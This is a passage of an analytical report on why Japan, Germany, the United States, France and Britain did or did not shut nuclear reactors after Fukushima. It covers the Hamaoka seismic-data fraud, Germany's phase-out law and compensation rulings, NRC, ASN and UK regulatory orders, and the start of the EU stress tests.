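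Reactor type made no visible difference to the shutdown, since PWRs went into inspection and stayed there just as BWRs did. Japan's record therefore shows that a country with two designs and about ten owners can still end up with no reactor running when every restart depends on the same kind of consent. It doesn't show how likely that outcome was, because there was only one accident, on Japanese soil and under one government. The outcome might have been different if people had trusted the regulator, or if the prime minister had not announced stress tests two days after a mayor agreed to a restart.

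### The Hamaoka data

Hamaoka, the plant Kan had closed because of its earthquake risk, became the centre of a scandal in 2026 over how its owner had calculated that risk.

Chubu had applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4. For the NRA's review, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the site might experience. It told the NRA that it would simulate 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and use the one closest to the average. Instead, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*, staff at first produced many sets of 20 and submitted the set they preferred. Later they picked the wave they wanted and chose 19 others that made it look average. The head of Chubu's nuclear department thought the intention had probably been to make the shaking appear smaller. In 2023 the NRA had found the resulting figure generally appropriate.

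A whistleblower exposed Chubu's misconduct with a tip-off in February 2025, according to the NRA's *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026), which covers its work up to the end of February 2026. NRA staff began questioning the company in May. Chubu admitted the misconduct in December and made it public on 5 January 2026. On 14 January the NRA ordered a full report and stopped reviewing both units. It also stopped work on any other Hamaoka application that would not directly reduce risk.

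In September, a committee of outside lawyers reported false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It had too few records to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News reports that the falsification had started by about 2012 and that managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The committee thought staff had acted under pressure from executives impatient for a restart.

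On 14 September Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that its president and chairman would step down at the end of the month. On 26 November it submitted a reform plan and announced penalties for seven former executives (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). NRA officials have since put the case in the most serious of four categories, according to Japanese media cited in Zhang's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026), and a penalty is due by the end of the year.

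It is less clear how far the fraud understated the danger. In a summary of its findings given to the government on 31 March, *報告の概要* (2026), Chubu Electric said it had been unable to establish how the misconduct affected the waves it selected.

### Were other operators checked?

The industry's own Atomic Energy Association (ATENA), whose members include Chubu and the other nuclear utilities, was the first to check the utilities' earthquake estimates. It began on 13 January and announced six days later that it had found no deliberate selection of waves at the other utilities. Its experts relied on what each company reported about its own methods (ATENA, 2026). This offers little reassurance, since Chubu's own account of its methods had misled the NRA for years.

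Akira Koike, a senior Communist politician, said in January that a contractor involved at Hamaoka had allegedly prepared earthquake data for other plants too, and he called for checks on all nuclear plants, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Koike calls for checking all NPPs for irregularities in seismic resilience data* (2026).

Accounts of what the NRA did about other companies differ. The campaign group WISE International (2026) reported in January that the NRA had begun investigating them for similar misconduct. The NRA's own account up to the end of February describes action only against Chubu, along with a plan to reconsider how it conducts reviews. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRA meant to urge the other companies to prepare their documents properly. ATENA is now drafting a standard procedure for choosing earthquake waves, which it will discuss with outside experts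 at public meetings held by the NRA.

Sugiyama, an NRA commissioner, doubts that tougher reviews are the answer. In his speech *JANSI Annual Conference 2026 挨拶*, given to an industry safety body, Sugiyama (2026) argued that a review that assumes the data are false would be unrealistic, because useful technical discussion requires each side to trust the other's competence and honesty. If he is right, the NRA will keep depending on whistleblowers to uncover this kind of fraud at plants of any design.

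So far, the scandal is known to have stopped only the restarts of Hamaoka 3 and 4. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken*, cites it alongside delays at several reactors as a reason why Japan's nuclear plans have stalled. But Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 started up in the same month that Chubu confessed, and a construction fault caused TEPCO's later delay. The inspection cycle still gives governors a chance to block restarts, as they did in 2011, because every running reactor has to stop for inspection and start again. But when Genkai 3 finished its inspection in October 2026, six weeks after the lawyers' report, it resumed operation as usual.

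## Germany's moratorium and phase-out

Japan's reactors stopped without an order, whereas Germany's chancellor and five state premiers chose eight reactors for the moratorium four days after the earthquake. Parliament closed them permanently within five months. German governments had argued for more than a decade about how to end nuclear power, and much of what they did in 2011 came from plans made before the accident.

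### The phase-out before Fukushima

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 intending to end nuclear power. It negotiated the terms with the electricity companies, partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation, and the result became law on 22 April 2002. The law banned new reactors but set no closing dates for the old ones. Each reactor received an allowance of electricity that it could still generate from 1 January 2000, and it lost the right to run once it had used this up. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the German text of a judgment by the Federal Constitutional Court, describes how the negotiators calculated it:

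allowance = years left of a 32-year life × reference output × 1.055

Each reactor's reference output was its average annual output in its five best years between 1990 and 1999. The negotiators thought 32 years gave an owner time to recover its investment and make a reasonable profit. Companies could transfer allowances, normally from older reactors to newer ones, so nobody knew exactly when the last reactor would close. The allowances totalled 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), and a large reactor generates about 10 TWh a year. Two old reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005, leaving 17, according to *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety.

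Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, elected in 2009, kept the goal of a phase-out but wanted to delay it. A law of 8 December 2010 allowed the reactors to generate another 1,804 TWh, which extended their operation by an average of twelve years. Reactors that started up in 1980 or earlier got eight more years, and newer ones got fourteen. The law took effect on 14 December, and Merkel suspended it exactly three months later.

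### From 11 to 15 March

The earthquake struck at 6:46 on Friday morning, German time. The federal environment ministry (BMU) and its technical adviser, GRS, opened situation centres the same day, according to the timetable in BMU's *IRRS follow-up mission Germany 2011* (2011). The environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a south-western state with four reactors, did the same.

On Saturday 12 March the first reactor building at Fukushima Daiichi exploded. A few hours later about 60,000 people demonstrated against Baden-Württemberg's Neckarwestheim plant, in a protest planned before the earthquake. On Sunday a crisis group of state ministers and party leaders met in Stuttgart to hear what the accident might mean for the state's plants.

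On Monday Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the lifetime extension. Stefan Mappus, Baden-Württemberg's premier and until then a firm supporter of nuclear power, appointed experts to review the state's reactors. About 110,000 people demonstrated in 450 towns that day, according to DW's *Off the grid* (2011).

On Tuesday 15 March Merkel met the premiers of the five states that had nuclear plants. They agreed to review all 17 reactors, to shut down the seven oldest in the meantime, and to leave an eighth, Krümmel, switched off. Mappus announced that the older reactor at Neckarwestheim would never restart. German officials still knew little about what had gone wrong in Japan, and GRS was working partly from documents about similar American plants.

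### A shutdown order on weak legal ground

Merkel had no power to suspend an act of parliament, so the government turned to section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This allows the supervising authority, a state ministry, to halt a plant that breaches the law or its licence, or whose radiation may endanger life, health or property. On 16 March the BMU wrote to the state ministries, asking them to use this power to halt the seven oldest reactors for three months. It argued that the events in Japan were reason enough to suspect a danger, and did not allege a breach at any of the reactors.

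Lawyers doubted from the start that the government could legally order the shutdowns. World Nuclear News' *Billion-euro nuclear shutdown in Germany* (2011) reported on the same day that a formal order would be hard to defend, and that some utility heads had decided to shut down voluntarily. According to The Local, the utility EnBW quietly switched off its two reactors overnight, while lawyers for E.ON, another utility, questioned whether the government could force a closure without a vote in parliament. Only RWE, which owned Biblis A and B in the state of Hesse, went to court over the orders it received.

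RWE won its case on 27 February 2013, when Hesse's higher administrative court ruled that both orders had been unlawful because the state ministry had not given the company a hearing or shown that the conditions of section 19(3) were met. The Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal that December. By then parliament had closed both reactors by law, so they did not restart. EnBW and E.ON later sued for damages, but regional courts rejected their claims in 2016, largely because they had not contested the orders at the time. RWE dropped its own damages claim as part of a wider settlement with the government.

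### Two commissions

The government asked two bodies for advice. One was the Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of nuclear experts that had advised federal ministers since 1958. It had to judge how well each plant would cope with events worse than it was designed to withstand. The Commission started on 17 March, sent the operators a questionnaire on 5 April and presented its findings on 17 May. It graded the plants on earthquakes, floods, station blackout, loss of cooling water, aircraft crashes and other hazards, generally on a three-level scale.

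The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* summarizes the main results. A tsunami like the one in Japan was practically impossible in Germany. Fukushima Daiichi could not withstand a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years, while German designs allowed for a once-in-10,000-years earthquake and a once-in-100,000-years flood. Every German plant had more emergency generators than Fukushima Daiichi and at least one additional secure power connection. Taking all the hazards together, the commission found no consistent difference between types of reactor or between old and new ones, because owners had added partly independent emergency systems to the older plants. Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report* notes that the commission's 116-page report makes no recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors.

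The commission had only two months. It assumed that each plant matched its licence, and it had to postulate most of its grading criteria because there was no time to derive them from analysis. The older plants did worse on one hazard, aircraft crashes. The commission could not confirm even the lowest level of protection at two PWRs, Biblis A and Biblis B, and two BWRs, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1. Engineers had known about this weakness for years, and it was unrelated to Fukushima.

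From 4 April to 28 May, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply considered whether Germany could still justify using nuclear power. Its 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the head of the chemical company BASF, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, and Ortwin Renn, who co-wrote the 1988 paper on the social amplification of risk.

*Germany's energy transition* (2011), by the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, concluded that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima, but the perception of them had. It gave three reasons for this: the accident had happened in a high-tech country, weeks later nobody could put a limit on the damage, and the reactors' designers had not allowed for the event that caused the accident. The third reason showed that risk assessments rest on assumptions that can turn out to be false.

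That reason is in tension with the claim that the risks had not changed. The physical danger at Biblis was the same on 12 March as on 10 March. But people had just learned that experts' assumptions fail more often than they had thought, and by Bayes' rule this gave them grounds to raise their estimate of that danger.

The members disagreed about how to judge the risk. Some held that a disaster with no clear limits in space or time cannot be weighed against benefits at all. Others wanted to compare nuclear power with its alternatives by consequences and probability. Both groups still agreed on a recommendation because they believed that Germany had less risky ways to make electricity. They called for an exit from nuclear power within ten years. They also wanted the eight reactors that the government had stopped for a safety check to stay shut, partly because the shutdown had shown that the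 country could manage without them.

The coalition announced its phase-out on 30 May, the date of the commission's report. Parliament's lower house passed the law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, and it took effect on 6 August. The law cancelled the extra electricity allowances granted in 2010, kept those of 2002 and, for the first time, gave every reactor a final closing date. The last three reactors were due to close by the end of 2022 but ran until April 2023 under a short extension.

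### Did the type of reactor matter?

The table lists the 17 reactors in the order they began commercial operation, with the closing dates in the 2011 law. The dates come from the Bundesverfassungsgericht.

| Reactor | Type | Start | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | PWR | February 1975 | August 2011 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | PWR | December 1976 | August 2011 |
| Biblis B | PWR | January 1977 | August 2011 |
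| Brunsbüttel | BWR | February 1977 | August 2011 |
| Isar 1 | BWR | March 1979 | August 2011 |
| Unterweser | PWR | September 1979 | August 2011 |
| Philippsburg 1 | BWR | March 1980 | August 2011 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | PWR | June 1982 | End of 2015 |
| Krümmel | BWR | March 1984 | August 2011 |
| Gundremmingen B | BWR | July 1984 | End of 2017 |
| Gundremmingen C | BWR | January 1985 | End of 2021 |
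| Grohnde | PWR | February 1985 | End of 2021 |
| Philippsburg 2 | PWR | April 1985 | End of 2019 |
| Brokdorf | PWR | December 1986 | End of 2021 |
| Isar 2 | PWR | April 1988 | End of 2022 |
| Emsland | PWR | June 1988 | End of 2022 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | PWR | April 1989 | End of 2022 |

The eight reactors that closed in 2011 were four BWRs and four PWRs. Germany closed 67% of its six BWRs and 36% of its 11 PWRs. This difference is weak evidence of a bias against the Fukushima type, because a random choice of eight of the 17 reactors would include four or more BWRs about a quarter of the time.

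Seven of the eight reactors were included because of their age. The government selected every reactor, whatever its type, that had started up before the end of 1980. (The BMU document gives the cutoff as "prior to 1980", which would have excluded Philippsburg 1.) The government had already used this cutoff before the accident, in the December 2010 law, to allocate extra operating years.

Krümmel is the exception, as it had to close even though Grafenrheinfeld, which started up almost two years earlier, kept running. Its design could be the reason, as it belonged to the "69 line", a series of German BWRs that also included Brunsbüttel, Isar 1 and Philippsburg 1. The 2011 law closed every reactor in that series that was still in operation. The Gundremmingen reactors were of a later series. But the government gave no safety reason for including Krümmel until its owners went to court, and the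 judges did not accept the one they considered. Reactors of the 69 line had reported more incidents on average, but nobody had identified a specific, current defect at Krümmel.

A more likely reason is that Krümmel had barely run since a transformer fire in 2007, so leaving it off did not reduce the electricity supply. Brunsbüttel had also been out of service since 2007, so the moratorium removed four PWRs and two BWRs from Germany's electricity supply.

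Gundremmingen is the clearest evidence that reactor design was not the criterion for closure. Its two BWRs were more similar to the Fukushima reactors than any others still running in Germany after March 2011, but one of them ran for another ten years, longer than two of the newer PWRs.

### Compensation

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it in a ruling whose main parts are available in English as *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The judges noted a nearly unanimous view that Fukushima had revealed no new dangers at German plants. They ruled that parliament could still speed up the phase-out, because whether to accept an extremely unlikely accident that could do enormous damage is largely a political decision, and lawmakers may take account of greater public fear.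 But they added that a wish to follow public opinion will often not be enough to justify a sudden change of policy that destroys legally protected investments.

The companies got nothing for the loss of the 1,804 TWh. The judges considered this a political gift that the companies had done little to earn and had held too briefly to rely on. The judges required compensation on two narrower points. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, while their competitors could. RWE stood to lose 36 to 42 TWh and Vattenfall about 46, mainly because of Krümmel, which had reached only 27 of its 32 years. The companies could also claim for money they had invested in their plants between parliament's vote for the extension in October 2010 and the letter of 16 March.

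Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it never took effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020). In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. Vattenfall also gave up a separate claim before an international arbitration tribunal. In 2017 the Constitutional Court had struck down a tax on nuclear fuel, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, and the companies recovered more than €6 billion as a result. That refund was not compensation for the phase-out.

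### Safety, votes or an old plan

New safety knowledge explains little of the moratorium or the closures. Ministers chose which reactors to shut down, then two days later asked the Reactor Safety Commission for a safety review, which recommended no closures. The moratorium is easier to defend than the closures, since a three-month pause is a reasonable precaution when nobody yet knows what went wrong. But on that reasoning the government should have stopped all 17 reactors, or those most exposed to floods and power cuts. Germany applied most of what it learned from Fukushima to the reactors that stayed open. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the commission made further recommendations in 2012 and found in 2017 that the operators' plans largely fulfilled them.

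The timing fits an electoral motive much better. Several states were about to vote, and the moratorium would run out in mid-June, after the last of these elections. In polls cited by DW, up to 80% of Germans opposed the lifetime extension and 72% favoured shutting the seven oldest reactors immediately. Merkel denied that she was after votes. But according to leaked minutes of a meeting with industrialists on 14 March, her economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, said that the coming elections were putting pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. He and the industry association both said the minutes were wrong.

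If the shutdown was meant to win votes, it failed. In a YouGov poll reported by The Local, 70% of respondents welcomed it, but 81% did not believe in Merkel's change of heart. Her party lost power on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, where it had led every government since 1953. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24% and supplied the first Green premier of any German state. The result probably made it harder for the coalition to restore the extension. But the elections cannot fully explain the phase-out law, because parliament passed it after they were over, when the next national election was more than two years away.

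The 2011 law was largely a return to the 2002 phase-out. The seven oldest reactors together had only about 43 TWh of their 2002 allowances left, roughly four years of output from one large reactor. The December 2010 law had given them another 421 TWh. RWE told the court that without this extension Biblis A would have closed in mid-2011 anyway. Across the whole fleet, the 2011 law left unused only 81 to 88 TWh of the electricity allowed in 2002, or about 3%. Krümmel is again the exception, with 88 TWh of its old allowance left when it closed.

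The old plan accounts for most of what Germany closed and when, and the elections help to explain the rush in March. Without the accident, though, the extension would have stayed in force at least until a different coalition took office. If the earthquake had come a year earlier, before the extension, Merkel would have had much less to reverse. The accident gave opponents of nuclear power the chance to revive a plan that most of them had never stopped supporting. That plan covered every reactor in the country, so the PWRs had to close despite their different design.

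## Why the United States, France and Britain kept their reactors running

After the Fukushima accident, the governments of the United States, France and Britain asked their nuclear regulators for a report and let the reactors run in the meantime. The three countries had 181 reactors at the end of 2010, about two fifths of the world's total, and none of their regulators ordered one to stop because of Fukushima. Germany's ministers, by contrast, chose which reactors to stop before asking for a safety review.

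### American reactors of the Fukushima type

The United States is the most surprising of the three, because many of its reactors closely resembled the ones that had melted down. *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012), issued by the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists 23 reactors with the Mark I containment used at Fukushima Daiichi's Units 1 to 5. All 23 were still operating a year after the accident. Eight more boiling water reactors had the Mark II, a slightly larger containment like the one at Unit 6.

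American regulators had known about the Mark I's weakness for decades. In 1972 a technical adviser, S. H. Hanauer, questioned containments that rely on a pool of water to condense steam. A 1975 study of reactor risks found that the Mark I was more likely than other containments to fail in a severe accident because its volume was about a sixth that of a large PWR containment. An NRC official quoted in Scientific American's *How Safe Are U.S. Nuclear Reactors?* called it "the worst one of all the containments we have".

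In 1989 the NRC asked owners of Mark I plants to install a hardened vent, a strong pipe that carries steam out of the containment before the pressure can break it. Every plant eventually installed one, but the NRC did not require them, and the designs varied. Some valves needed mains electricity, while others relied on batteries or compressed air.

Fukushima Daiichi also had hardened vents, but its operators could not open them from the control room after the plant lost power. The NRC acknowledged that many American vents had similar valves, so those plants shared the fault.

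### Why the task force let them run

President Obama asked for a safety review on 17 March 2011, and the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started one six days later. Six NRC officials, known as the Near-Term Task Force, reported on 12 July in *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* (Miller, Cubbage et al., 2011). They made twelve recommendations and proposed no shutdowns. They concluded that continued operation posed no "imminent risk" because a sequence of events like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States and plants already had some means of limiting the damage.

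Some of those means dated from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the NRC ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. One commissioner added, in a vote published by the NRC (2012), that Japanese operating limits had delayed venting, contrary to American practice.

"Unlikely" is a weak reassurance, since TEPCO would have said the same about a 14-metre wave in 2010. But the Task Force wanted every plant to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards, and to have equipment that would work even if the new estimates were also too low. It took floods especially seriously because a small rise in water level can greatly increase the damage. About five metres of water covered the ground at Units 1 to 4, but a single metre was enough to disable much of the safety equipment at Units 5 and 6.

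Miller and colleagues also criticized their own agency, the NRC. They described its rules as a "patchwork" of requirements and voluntary measures, and thought voluntary measures should no longer substitute for requirements. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had adopted a number of general improvements with little connection to the accident, and it later withdrew some of them because they did little for safety. To avoid repeating that mistake, Miller and colleagues considered only weaknesses that Fukushima had revealed.

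### The orders of March 2012

The NRC issued three orders on 12 March 2012. One applied only to the 31 BWRs with Mark I or Mark II containments, whose owners had to install vents that would work during a long station blackout. Each vent had to carry away steam equivalent to 1% of the reactor's full heat output, because decay heat falls to that level within hours of shutdown. Another, *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses With Regard to Reliable Spent Fuel* (2012), required every plant to install better instruments in its used fuel pools.

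The third also covered every power reactor, whatever its type. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) told owners to prepare for the loss of power and normal cooling at all the reactors on a site at once. The measures ordered after 2001 had assumed damage to part of one reactor. The new plans had to cover three phases:

1. Operators cool the fuel with whatever permanent equipment still works, such as steam-driven pumps and batteries.
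2. They connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant.
3. Heavier equipment arrives from elsewhere and keeps the fuel cool indefinitely.

The Task Force had wanted plants to be able to last eight hours on permanent equipment alone and 72 hours without outside help. The NRC instead adopted a more flexible approach after the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, proposed a scheme called FLEX in December 2011. Plants bought their own portable equipment and stored it where a flood or earthquake should not destroy it. The industry also opened two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can send equipment to any plant within about a day. Owners had to finish the work by the end of 2016 at the latest.

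The orders are in tension with the decision to let the reactors run. Under the NRC's backfit rule, a new requirement for an existing plant must normally improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. The rule makes an exception for measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC used to require the vents and the portable equipment. If those measures were necessary, the plants arguably lacked adequate protection until they had them. The NRC answered that complying with existing rules is presumed to be enough until new information shows that more is needed. That can justify some delay, though nearly five years is a long one.

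The commissioners justified the pool instruments only as "enhanced protection" and granted an exemption from the backfit rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders*. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to revise how it sets new requirements for existing plants.

### American critics and the NRC's replies

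On 13 April 2011 the campaign group Beyond Nuclear petitioned the NRC to immediately suspend the licences of all Mark I reactors. More than 10,000 people later joined the petition. Within eight days the NRC refused to take immediate action, and in January 2015 it rejected the rest of the petition. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* gives the reasons.

The petitioners argued that Fukushima had proved the design inadequate, because the containments there failed even with hardened vents. The NRC replied that it had ordered better vents in June 2013, when it replaced its original vent order with a stricter one. The new order required vents to work even after the core had melted, despite intense heat, radiation and hydrogen.

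Beyond Nuclear also wanted owners to move older used fuel from their pools into dry casks, because it believed the accident had exposed the fuel in Fukushima's pools to the air. The petition was wrong about this, as those pools were structurally intact and the fuel had stayed under water.

Paul Gunter, who had started the petition, accepted that some reactors had made some of the changes but called the efforts "inadequate half measures", as Common Dreams (2015) reported. His criticism was fair on timing, because the NRC was treating his complaints as resolved by orders that many plants were still carrying out and a rule it had not finished writing. When the commissioners finished the rule in 2019, they voted three to two to drop a requirement that the backup equipment withstand the newly calculated floods and earthquakes. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant. In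 2015, the commissioners had also decided not to require vent filters, which Japan requires before a BWR can restart.

NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko, another critic, cast the only vote against licensing two new PWRs at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, because the licence did not require the owner to make the post-Fukushima changes before starting the reactors. The mitigation order issued a month later largely met his objection by requiring owners of new reactors to comply before loading fuel.

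The industry thought the Task Force's recommendations went further than the evidence justified. In NEI Nuclear Notes' *NRC’s 90 Day Report from the Fukushima Task Force* (2011), the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that many of them cited little data from the accident. The Task Force had admitted that much of the information was missing or unreliable. But it was clear, even without a full reconstruction of the meltdowns, that a flood could disable every generator on a site.

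### France's hard core

All 58 French reactors were PWRs run by the largely state-owned company EDF. On 23 March 2011 Prime Minister François Fillon asked the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) to examine them. ASN asked EDF what would happen at each plant if a flood or earthquake exceeded the design level and power and cooling failed, which are dangers for any reactor, including those that differ in design from Fukushima's.

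On 3 January 2012, ASN concluded that the plants were safe enough that none needed to close immediately, but that to continue operating they would have to become more robust against extreme events as quickly as possible. In June it made the improvements legally binding.

The main requirement was a "hard core" (*noyau dur*) at every plant, a small set of equipment that the owner selects and protects much better than the rest. Rebuilding a whole plant to survive an extreme earthquake would be very expensive. The hard core has to prevent the fuel from melting or limit the damage if it does, avoid a large release of radioactive material, and let staff manage the emergency. Each reactor got an additional diesel generator, in its own reinforced building, that can power essential pumps and instruments if a flood disables the ordinary generators. Plants also need a protected emergency control centre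 and an extra source of water that can feed the steam generators.

EDF also created a rapid response force, the FARN, with about 300 people at four regional bases. Its teams train to reach a stricken plant within 12 hours and to have pumps, generators and other equipment fully working within 24. They must be able to help every reactor on a site at once, including all six at Gravelines.

The French and American schemes overlap, but the American one relies more on portable equipment and the French one more on permanent generators in bunkers. Portable equipment is cheaper, and plants can buy it within months, but tired people have to connect it, perhaps in the dark and among debris. A permanent generator can start much faster, but it could fail in a flood or earthquake worse than its bunker was designed to survive. France uses the FARN to cover some of that risk.

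Greenpeace and other French critics objected that ASN's review left out terrorist attacks and that the improvements would take far too long. ASN responded to the delay by working in stages, with mobile equipment first and permanent installations later. Even so, French reactors ran for years without protection that ASN considered a condition of running. ASN had to extend the deadline for the new diesel generators from the end of 2018 to the end of 2020, and work on other parts of the hard core continues into the 2030s.

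### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

Within days of the earthquake, the British energy secretary, Chris Huhne, asked Mike Weightman, the chief nuclear inspector, for a report. Weightman produced an interim report on 18 May 2011 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Japanese earthquake and tsunami*, 2011) and a fuller one that autumn. The interim report's main finding was that there was no need to curtail the operation of British nuclear plants (Engineer Live, *Japanese nuclear crisis*).

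His first reason was that a magnitude 9 earthquake and a 14-metre tsunami were far beyond the most extreme events Britain could expect, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament (2011).

Another reason was that Britain had no BWRs. Eighteen of its 19 reactors were gas-cooled: four old Magnox units and 14 advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs). Their carbon dioxide coolant cannot boil away, and it keeps circulating by itself if the blowers stop, provided that the circuit stays pressurised and the boilers have water. The core also heats up slowly, because an AGR produces about 3 megawatts of heat per cubic metre of core, compared with about 50 in a BWR and 100 in a PWR, and much of the core is graphite, which absorbs a lot of heat.

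In an AGR with a heat output of 1,500 megawatts, decay heat of 1% is 15 megawatts. Spread evenly through 1,000 tonnes of graphite, that would warm it by roughly 30°C an hour. The actual time available is shorter than this suggests, because the fuel gets hotter than the graphite around it and decay heat is above 1% at first. Still, operators would have many hours to restore cooling, whereas core damage at Fukushima's Unit 1 began within five hours of the tsunami.

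The design argument cannot have been decisive, because the nineteenth reactor, Sizewell B, is a PWR and also kept running. Although the other reactors were gas-cooled, Weightman's interim report made 25 recommendations for areas to review, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. These included flooding, backup power and whether sites cut off by a disaster could get enough carbon dioxide and fresh water.

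The environmental blog lowcarbonkid (2011) noted that critics called the review "rushed". Weightman had conceded in May that the full facts were not yet clear, and he led an IAEA mission to Japan before writing the final report, which kept the same conclusion. Ministers' impartiality was more open to doubt. Emails made public in June 2011 showed that business department officials had contacted nuclear companies within days of the earthquake to coordinate a reassuring message. Huhne, in *Final Fukushima report published*, took Weightman's findings as proof that Britain had one of the best nuclear safety regimes in the world, a much stronger claim than that its reactors need not close.

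### Comparing the explanations

| | United States | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, end of 2010 | 69 PWRs, 35 BWRs | 58 PWRs | 18 gas-cooled, 1 PWR |
| Share of electricity, 2010 | About 20% | About 75% | About 16% |
| Regulator's first main verdict | July 2011 | January 2012 | May 2011 |
| Next national election | November 2012 | April 2012 | May 2015 |
| Main parties | Both broadly in favour | Right in favour, left divided | Largest two in favour, junior coalition partner historically opposed |

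All three countries kept their reactors running, so comparing them only with one another cannot show why they did. Adding Germany and Japan helps, but there are then only five countries and at least five explanations, several of which occur together. These cases can still refute simple claims. For instance, the 23 American reactors show that sharing a design with the reactors that failed is not enough to get a reactor closed.

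France had an obvious reason to keep its reactors running, since it could not have replaced three quarters of its electricity at short notice. Dependence on nuclear power does not explain the decisions of Britain and the United States, which relied on it less than Germany, where it supplied roughly a quarter of the electricity, or Japan, where it supplied about 30%.

The regulators' standing probably mattered more. The NRC, ASN and the British inspectors had clear legal powers and were respected enough for governments to cite their findings, whereas Japan's NISA had lost its credibility in the accident. But a respected regulator only helps politicians who want a reason to wait. German experts also found no reason to close the older reactors, and Merkel's government closed them anyway. American and British public opinion, as measured in later surveys, gave those governments little reason to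 seek a different verdict.

An explanation based on party politics fits all three cases fairly well. Obama and most Republicans supported new reactors. In Britain, both Labour and the Conservatives wanted new plants. Huhne's party, the Liberal Democrats, had long opposed them, and he had once called nuclear power a failed technology. But the party had accepted a coalition agreement that allowed companies to build new plants without public subsidy. Merkel, by contrast, faced two large opposition parties whose plan to close the reactors had previously been law.

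The timing of elections explains less than the German case suggests. France held the second round of its local elections on 27 March 2011, the same day Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, and President Sarkozy closed no reactors. Britain had elections in Scotland, Wales and many English districts less than eight weeks after the earthquake. An approaching election seems to put pressure on a government to close reactors only where nuclear power could decide the result.

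All three countries had organised opponents of nuclear power, but they had fewer ways to stop a reactor. Vermont is the clearest example. In 2010 its state senate voted 26 to 4 against letting Vermont Yankee, a Mark I reactor, run beyond March 2012. The NRC renewed the reactor's licence for 20 years on 21 March 2011, ten days after the earthquake. The state tried to close it, but federal courts ruled that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. An American state legislature that passed laws therefore had less power over a reactor than a Japanese governor, who could keep one off without a legal veto. Vermont Yankee closed at the end of 2014 because its owner was losing money on it.

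French opponents got further, but it took them nine years to get one plant closed. In November 2011 the Greens made an electoral pact with the Socialists that envisaged closing 24 reactors by 2025. François Hollande, the Socialist elected president the following May, promised to close only Fessenheim, the country's oldest plant, during his term and to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half by 2025. Fessenheim's two PWRs shut in 2020, under his successor, although ASN had judged both fit to run for another ten years if EDF made improvements.

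## What the safety reviews found across different designs

The American, French and British regulators each reviewed only their own reactors. The EU stress tests of 2011 and 2012 applied the same questions to PWRs, BWRs, heavy-water reactors and gas-cooled reactors. They therefore offer the best engineering evidence on whether Fukushima's lessons apply across reactor designs.

EU heads of government asked for the tests on 25 March 2011, two weeks after the earthquake. The European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the EU's national regulators, agreed on the questions in May.

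### Three stages and no pass mark

ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) describes how the tests worked. Operators had until 31 October 2011 to assess their own plants and propose improvements. National regulators checked these assessments and reported by the end of the year. Between January and April 2012, more than 70 reviewers from 24 European countries examined the national reports. They sent over 2,000 written questions and spent two weeks in Luxembourg interviewing the regulators. Teams of eight then went to each country for three or four days and visited one plant there. No reviewer joined the team for their own country.

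Fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in the stress tests voluntarily. The tests covered 145 reactors in the EU, of which 132 were still operating in October 2012. According to EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), a reprint of the European Commission's questions and answers, the reviewers visited 54 of the 145 and relied on documents and interviews for the rest.

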